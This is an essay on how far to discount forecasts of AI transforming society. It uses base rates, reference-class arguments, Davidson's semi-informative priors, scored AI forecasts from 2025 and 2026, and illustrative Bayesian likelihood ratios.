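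An arrival rate gives too small a discount on a claim about transformation. Karnofsky comes close to making this mistake when he answers sceptics such as the economist Tyler Cowen, who asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future. He argues that even if forecasts of transformative AI are no better than Asimov's, which were right about 50% of the time on hard questions, people should take seriously the idea that AI could make this the most important century. Many of Asimov's hits were devices, such as telephones with screens for reading documents, so his rate can't support a 50% chance that society will be transformed. Karnofsky's conclusion still holds, because even a 5% chance of a change that large would deserve a lot of attention.

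A listener can also discount a claim twice for the same failed forecasts. One method starts from the base rate and adds evidence. Another starts from the claimant's own probability and cuts it by as much as similar claimants overshot. Kahn and Wiener probably gave their innovations more than an 83% chance, and 45% came about, so a similar claim might deserve a cut of nearly half. A listener who combines the two methods counts the failed forecasts of the 1960s once in the base rate and again in the cut. Many careful forecasters have also already discounted their own claims. If a forecaster first thought 60% and then halved it because such forecasts usually fail, a listener who halves it again gets 15%, although the record justified 30%.

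Finally, people sometimes treat a low base rate as if it were evidence against a particular claim. In the example of 1,000 technologies, 96% of the heralded ones fail, and that rate applies equally to the eight that will succeed. A listener who learns the rate should lower their estimate of a heralded technology's chance of success to 4%, but hearing the same rate from another sceptic should not lower it further. Concluding that the technology won't succeed requires evidence about the technology itself.

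The mistake is tempting because the prediction is nearly always right. Someone who says that none of the 1,000 technologies will transform society is right 99% of the time but misses all ten that will. In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, Alexander (2022) gives "a new technology won't change everything" as an example of a rule that is almost always right. He argues that experts who rely on the rule add nothing to it and could be replaced by an object with the rule written on it. The rule's rare failures are often the cases that people most needed the experts to catch.

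### Whose reference class

All of these calculations need a starting share, and the people with the strongest disagreements about AI also dispute where to get it. Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on advanced AI, argued about this on a mailing list in October 2005. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) argued that an outside view needs past cases that are almost interchangeable. He wrote that AI has no such cases and that people tend to choose their analogies after they have decided on the answer.

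Hanson (2005), replying in the same thread, suggested using the class of events that somebody predicted and said were unlike anything before, which would include AI as Yudkowsky described it. One could collect such predictions and count how many came true. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of what he would find, so choosing the class amounted to choosing the result. He asked why Hanson shouldn't instead use predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson answered that people are strongly inclined to treat their own case as unique, and that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement on detailed reasoning.

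The dispute came up again on the group blog LessWrong, where the writer taw argued that belief in a coming "Singularity" (a sudden leap in machine intelligence) belongs in the same class as other beliefs in a coming new world, none of which came true. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, called this sort of exchange "reference class tennis" and gave two other classes that lead to very different forecasts.

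| Who proposed it | Reference class | What it implies for AI |
|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs in the coming of a new world | Nothing of the kind will happen |
| Hanson | Jumps to a faster rate of growth, such as farming and industry | An economy that doubles every week or two |
| Yudkowsky | The origin of life, and the change from evolution to human design | A break so large that "more of the same" will look foolish |

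Yudkowsky doesn't want anyone to adopt his reference class. He would rather drop analogies and reason about causes, even if that yields only weak and vague predictions. He accepts the outside view for cases like students' homework, where each new assignment is much like the earlier ones. In one experiment, students expected to finish ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they had on earlier assignments. His test for using the outside view is whether the new case is as similar to the past cases as they are to each other.

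Heralded technologies fail this test, since office computers have little in common with human hibernation. But Yudkowsky's alternative, reasoning about causes, has a poor record too. Kahn, Wiener and RAND's panels were experts who reasoned about how technologies worked and what would follow, and most of what they predicted didn't arrive on time. The scored lists can't show that AI resembles the other items on them, but they do show how often informed people were wrong when they reasoned as Yudkowsky proposes.

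In a comment under the post, Hanson denied ever trying to end the discussion. He proposed that each side state which features of past cases it relies on and how well predictions based on those features have done. By that standard, heralded technologies have an advantage over the three classes in the table, because other people listed them before anyone knew the outcomes, and the lists still include the failures.

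Many of the reference classes people use contain only successes or only failures. Sceptics who compare AI with blockchain and the metaverse have picked only flops, so the success rate of their class is zero by construction. Chen, in *AI is Going to Change Everything (Even if You Lose Money)*, makes the opposite mistake. He begins with supersonic airliners, the Segway and blockchain, and writes that reasoning about AI must start from "this base rate of failed predictions". He then compares AI with general-purpose technologies such as the printing press and the computer, and concludes that AI is almost certainly transformative on their scale. But that list includes only technologies that transformed something, and the base rate was meant to help answer whether AI belongs on it.

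Another response is that AI is too different to fit any of these classes. CFG points out that AI can produce reasoning that nobody designed, can help develop better AI, and can reach millions of users through existing networks. These are good reasons to raise the starting probability. A listener can either choose a narrower class of technologies that share these features or keep the broad class and treat the features as evidence, but doing both would count the features twice.

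*You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class*, a 2025 post, argues that historical base rates of what one person can achieve no longer apply now that models can prove a lemma or draft a paper in an afternoon. Zucker, in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, accepts "things continue roughly as they were" as a sensible default but thinks it fails for events outside the range of past experience. Both may be right about AI, but people also said that blockchain was outside the range of past experience, so the assertion alone can't have a large likelihood ratio. A measured result that ordinary technologies rarely produce would move the odds.

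Part of the disagreement is over what "outside view" means. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, lists about eight methods that people call by that name, including extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve an actual reference class. The other uses benefit from the good reputation of reference classes without involving one. For example, someone who says "forecasts like this are always too optimistic, so I'll add ten years" is correcting for a bias by intuition, because they didn't get the ten years from a count of past cases. Kokotajlo doesn't object to any of the methods and asks only that people say which one they are using. His examples of actual reference classes include the four that Tom Davidson used for AI.

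### Davidson's four classes

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for Open Philanthropy, weights several imperfect reference classes instead of defending one. He estimates when somebody will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His estimate doesn't cover what happens to society afterwards.

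He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort went into the field each year and that AGI has not arrived. The simplest formula this person could use is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success on the next try after n failures and no successes. With 64 years of failure by 2020, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the following year and a 20% chance by 2036.

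Davidson rejects this result because the rule starts from a 50% chance of success in the very first year, and so implies a 91% chance that researchers would have built AGI by 1966. Counting in months instead of years raises that to 99%. He replaces the 50% with a first-year chance of 1/N, chosen by comparison with other technologies. In his preferred version, the chance after n years of failure is:

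p = 1 / (N + n)

If N is 300, the chance of AGI in a given year falls only from 1/300 in 1956 to 1/364 after 64 years without success, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%. Six decades without AGI are weak evidence against it for anyone who expected it to be hard. In this model, someone would reach a much lower estimate only if they believed before research started that AGI would probably take many hundreds or thousands of years.

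He gets N from four reference classes.

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000, with estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most |
| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technology that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly |
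| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The class of society-transforming technologies is the closest to the sceptical argument. Davidson assumes that history contains two such transformations and spreads the chance of another over the years in proportion to technological progress. AGI in particular must be less likely in any year than *some* transformative technology, so the chance of the latter is an upper limit for AGI. A first-year chance of 1/130 gives about 8% by 2036. This is more useful than "none of the hundred" from Kahn and Wiener's list, because it covers a stated period and doesn't imply that a rare event is impossible. But it rests on two cases at most, and Davidson allows that history may contain no development comparable to AGI.

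The classes with the best data are not the most relevant ones. Researchers have counted how long mathematical conjectures take to resolve, but Davidson doubts that building AGI is much like proving a theorem. The class he trusts most is based on 11 successful scientific and technological efforts, which took a median of 75 years to complete. He picked them partly because they succeeded, so he lowers the estimate to compensate. He combines the four classes by judgment and settles on about 1/300, with a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100.

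Calendar years ignore how fast the field is growing, so Davidson also tries two versions that count each 1% rise in total research effort, or in the computing used for the largest AI system, as another try. Both were growing quickly in 2020, so the central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% with calendar years to 8% with research effort and 15% with computing. He gives each of the three versions a weight of 30% and reserves 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built. The simple weighted average is 8.1%, and his full calculation, which also adjusts the weights for the failures so far, gives about 8%. Other choices he finds plausible give estimates from 1% to 18%. His central estimate for 2100 is 20%.

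Weighting the reference classes doesn't stop people from arguing for the class that suits them, but it limits how much they can gain by it. A class that implies 40%, given a weight of one fifth, adds eight percentage points to the average, and everyone can see where those points came from. The weights are still subjective. Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens with a complaint about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions through the text. Davidson's most important assumption is N, and he says that others could reasonably differ from the figures he drew from the classes by a factor of three or more.

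Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the model as a series of trials with the same unknown chance of success, like tosses of a bent coin. In a comment on *Grokking*, one reader calls the result useless because research has no clear "first trial" that could have a sensible probability. Davidson's method partly avoids this problem. If the first-trial chance is set so that success within, say, the first 20 years has a probability of 10%, the forecast is nearly the same whether a trial is a month or a year. The reader is still right that someone has to choose the 10%.

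A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* observed that the same prior should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and other heralded technologies in the same classes. This is a fair test, since a method that predicted far too many transformative technologies would be a bad one. Davidson runs his own version of it with his class of technologies under development in 2020. If ten fields were each pursuing a transformative technology with a 1/300 chance of success a year, one would succeed about every thirty years, which is faster than history suggests but not absurd.

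Davidson deliberately leaves out everything about how AI works and what it can do, which some people consider the most important evidence. In 2020, the calendar-year version of his formula gave a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. After six more years without AGI, it gives a 2.6% chance for the remaining ten years, and it would give the same figure if AI had made no progress between 2020 and 2026.

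## What AI's own record does to the discount

Generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, reached wide use within four years of ChatGPT's release, and most people who forecast its progress in 2025 and 2026 underestimated it. Claims about what AI will be able to do therefore warrant only a small discount. This record is much weaker evidence about whether AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did, because nearly all the forecasts whose dates have passed were about test scores and sales.

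### Where AI stands on the ladder

AI's place on the ladder depends on what counts as AI. *A few notes on the state of AI right now* (Karpf, 2026) discusses a journalist who tried to live without AI for 48 hours and found it nearly impossible, because power grids, grocery supply chains and spam filters all use machine learning. Karpf, who is sceptical of AI, replies that going two days without *generative* AI would be trivially easy. By the journalist's definition, AI may already have reached the top rung, because that definition includes the automated choice of adverts and posts that put data mining there.

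The table grades only generative AI. Most of the evidence comes from Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Rung | Reached by December 2026? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | Yes | By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics |
| In practical use | Yes | By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had revenue of $100 billion a year |
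| In wide use | Yes, but thinly at work | More than a billion people use AI, but it assisted only 5.7% of work at the end of 2025 |
| Society changed | No | There has been no large effect on GDP or employment |

AI has demonstrated demanding skills other than mathematics, such as forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared the ten best AI forecasting programs with ten professional forecasters. The professionals led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 0.26 points in summer 2026, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program.

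The figure for work is the weakest in the table. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI assisted 4.1% of American work hours in late 2024, the middle of a range from 1.6% to 6.6%. The 5.7% for 2025 falls inside that range, so it is hard to say how fast use at work is growing.

The top grade would change under a looser definition of transformation. CFG notes that some writers count the reorganisation of a single industry as transformative, and programming may already qualify. Karpf accepts that AI is a big change for programmers but calls it "interesting, but bounded". A change in one profession is much smaller than a change in how a whole society produces or lives.

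The largest claims, however, are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which doesn't exist yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 that defined AGI as AI able to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100 and, if it did come, a 25% chance that it would come by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20% chance by 2039.

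*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Nobody has built such AI yet, so anyone assessing a claim about "AI" needs to know whether it refers to this future technology or to the current product, which a billion people use.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts about AI with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records in tournaments on world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

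Two other sets of forecasts provide a check on Todd's. Murphy and colleagues surveyed 339 experts, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered an online survey. The revenue figures in the table are annualised, showing what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

| What they forecast | Who | Forecast | Outcome |
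|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Online survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| FrontierMath score, 2030 | Experts | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | Online survey | 88% | 80.9% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Online survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
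| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem, end of 2025 | Online survey | 2% | about 0.6% |

FrontierMath consists of problems that might take a mathematics doctoral student several days, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix real software bugs. Todd made his forecast in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most, yet AI passed his figure for the end of 2026 a year early. One mistake he identifies is thinking in percentage points. On the curve that scores were following, going from 2% to 4% was as big a step as from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expected the same number of points each year would predict far too little progress.

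"Almost everyone" in Todd's title is a little too strong. Respondents to the online survey were almost exactly right about FrontierMath in 2025 and too optimistic about SWE-bench. They were an unusual group, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even they underestimated revenue by nearly half, partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure. But tripling the correct figure, $6.4 billion, would still have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

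The biggest surprise came in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, in about 2054. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' study gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd himself put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the seven.

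Older forecasts also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the AI progress that occurred on four measures, and experts gave 24.6%. One of the four was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance.

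*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario that leads to superhuman AI, is the best-known forecast that ran too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, graded it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July 2026. At those rates, a year of predicted progress takes 16 to 18 months. Revenue again exceeded the forecast. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

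### Four decades of AI in Japan's surveys

These scorings cover only a few years. Japan's national surveys go back much further, but they show only how often experts thought AI was worth asking about. 岸本 and 富澤 searched about 10,000 survey topics for "AI" or its Japanese equivalent and found one or the other in 122.

| Survey | 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
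| Topics that mention AI | 13 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 29 | 44 |

AI's share of all topics grew even faster than the number of AI topics, from about 1% in 1992 to about 5% in 2025. Early topics included a teaching program with a veteran teacher's knowledge, a home adviser on family matters and, in four consecutive surveys, an AI made by joining computer chips to living cells. Topics in 2025 included using AI to create jobs and halve working hours, and what to do if AI surpasses people.

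The two peaks follow general excitement about AI. Panels choose their topics a few years before a survey appears, and 岸本 and 富澤 match the peaks to AI booms that began around 1980 and 2010.

The count would have been a poor guide to what came next. It was near its first peak in 1992, when AI was heading into a slump. It reached zero in 2010, two years before a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the advances behind today's systems. The panels also expected more from AI than is implied by the count of zero, because a keyword search misses a topic on, say, automatic translation if the panel didn't call it AI, and the term was out of fashion in 2010.

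The surveys show that people heralded AI long before it could do what they hoped, so enthusiasm alone deserves little weight. But 岸本 and 富澤 count mentions, not outcomes, so the surveys don't show that the enthusiasm was wrong. The 44 topics of 2025 are not independent pieces of evidence that AI will matter, because everyone on the panels had seen ChatGPT by then.

### Why the discount might be small

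In 1967, anyone hearing about Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations had to allow for the chance that any one of them wouldn't arrive by 2000, and more than half didn't. Generative AI already exists, so that doubt no longer applies to it.

AI results in 2025 and 2026 also mostly exceeded the typical forecast, whereas a discount is meant to correct for forecasts that are too optimistic.

Whatever made superforecasters and academics underestimate AI in the 2022 tournament was probably specific to AI rather than general caution, since the same participants expected too much of climate technology. Superforecasters thought machines would be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts thought 0.6 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

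The outside view itself may explain the forecasters' errors on AI. Superforecasters are known for starting from base rates, and in this tournament individual forecasters did no better overall than a rule that nothing would change. Such a rule works well for most questions but badly for a technology that is speeding up. None of the scorings tests this explanation, but it is a reason for caution about applying a historical rate to AI without considering anything else.

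For claims about what AI will be able to do in the next year or two, the record supports moving the predicted date later more than lowering the probability. Todd's rule for company leaders and the grades for *AI 2027* both suggest allowing up to 1.5 times the predicted time in a typical case, and three times in a bad one.

### Why it might still be large

Only forecasts with short deadlines have come due. Murphy and colleagues report that the leaders of AI companies expect human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and most of that period is still to come. The leaders' good score so far rests on smaller claims. Mullins's earlier work with Fye found that technology forecasts for the next ten years did far better than longer ones, so a good record over 18 months only weakly supports a forecast about 2040.

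Eighteen months is also a short time to establish which way forecasts err. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 review of 64 AI questions that found weak and inconclusive signs of the opposite bias, towards expecting progress too soon. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress that year had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but well short of the very fast progress he had considered a serious possibility. A tally made that month might have reached a different main conclusion from Todd's.

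The forecasts themselves have been unstable. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's dates had hardly changed. By November the group expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, mainly because of one estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November at less than 4%. His forecast was another error on the low side, but the group's dates could move back if the next estimate is lower.

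The more basic objection is that a gain in AI's abilities is not the same as a change in society. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later made about equally accurate forecasts for 2025, so that year's results are little help in deciding which group is right. Likewise, in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. On the online survey's question about public concern, which did deal with society's response to AI, respondents guessed about three times too high.

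AI also has to meet a far bigger claim than earlier technologies did. *AI 2027* predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the industrial revolution. No technology heralded since 1960 has had an impact close to that. Karpf concludes that the promised AI future is vaporware (a product that its maker announces but never delivers), though AI itself is not. He offers no test of this, and his example of coding tools shows only that AI has limits so far.

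### Putting numbers on the disagreement

In a 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters something close to whether, by 2040, AI will have changed society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI would be a "technology of the millennium", on a par with agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans, for a total of 35%. Superforecasters' total was 31.5%. The experts' 35% is well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 implied by the same survey. Some experts may expect a huge impact without AGI, or a few very high answers may have pulled up the 35%, which is an average, while the AGI figures are medians.

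Three starting rates are defensible for someone who knows nothing about what AI can do:

- **1%.** None of Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations had such an effect, which at this rate would happen about 37% of the time.
- **3%.** This is about the highest rate that is easy to square with a hundred innovations and no successes.
- **8%.** This is Davidson's estimate for AGI by 2036, which ignores what AI systems can do. It is generous, since AGI could arrive without transforming society by 2040.

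The likelihood ratios below are invented, but a sceptic and a believer could each defend theirs.

| Evidence | Sceptic's ratio | Believer's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| AI passed tests and solved mathematics problems years early | 1.5 | 5 |
| A billion people use AI, and sales are growing several-fold a year | 2 | 4 |
| GDP and employment show no large effect yet | 0.8 | 1 |
| All three multiplied | 2.4 | 20 |

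The sceptic gives the early successes little weight because society went on much as before after a similar surprise in 2016, when a computer beat one of the world's best Go players about ten years sooner than many experts expected. The believer answers that Go is a game, whereas solving open problems is researchers' work, and research brought about earlier transformations. The sceptic also counts the lack of an effect on GDP slightly against AI, but the believer points out that electric motors went thirty years without one.

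Multiplying the starting odds by these ratios gives the probability that each listener should end with.

| Starting rate | With the sceptic's evidence | With the believer's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 17% |
| 3% | 7% | 38% |
| 8% | 17% | 63% |

A sceptic who starts at 3% discounts the experts' 35% by 28 percentage points, to 7%, while a believer who starts at the same rate doesn't discount it at all. To reach 35%, a listener who starts at 1% needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 53. The required ratio is about 17 for a listener who starts at 3% and about 6 for one who starts at 8%.

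The choice of starting rate and the reading of the evidence matter about equally. Going from 1% to 8% multiplies the odds by 8.6, and going from the sceptic's reading of the evidence to the believer's multiplies them by 8.3. The sceptic and the believer differ most over the early successes, where the believer's ratio is more than three times the sceptic's. They agree on what AI did and when, but disagree about how often a technology does such things without going on to change society much.

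The more modest claim that AI will matter as much as electricity or computers needs less evidence. About 9% of the innovations on Kahn and Wiener's list that arrived became general-purpose technologies, and experts in the 2026 survey gave AI a 70% chance of having at least this much impact by 2040. Moving from 9% to 70% requires evidence that multiplies the odds by about 24. The evidence for this claim is also stronger, because the claim is mostly about wide use across many industries.

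Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the deadline. Suppose two people both give a 50% chance that AI will outperform experts at nearly every task by 2030. One thinks such AI would have a 70% chance of transforming society within ten years, which gives a 35% chance of transformation by 2040. The other expects hospitals, courts and factories to take decades to reorganise, so puts the chance of transformation within ten years at 10%, which gives 5% by 2040. More test scores would not bring their forecasts closer together, because they already agree about what AI will be able to do.
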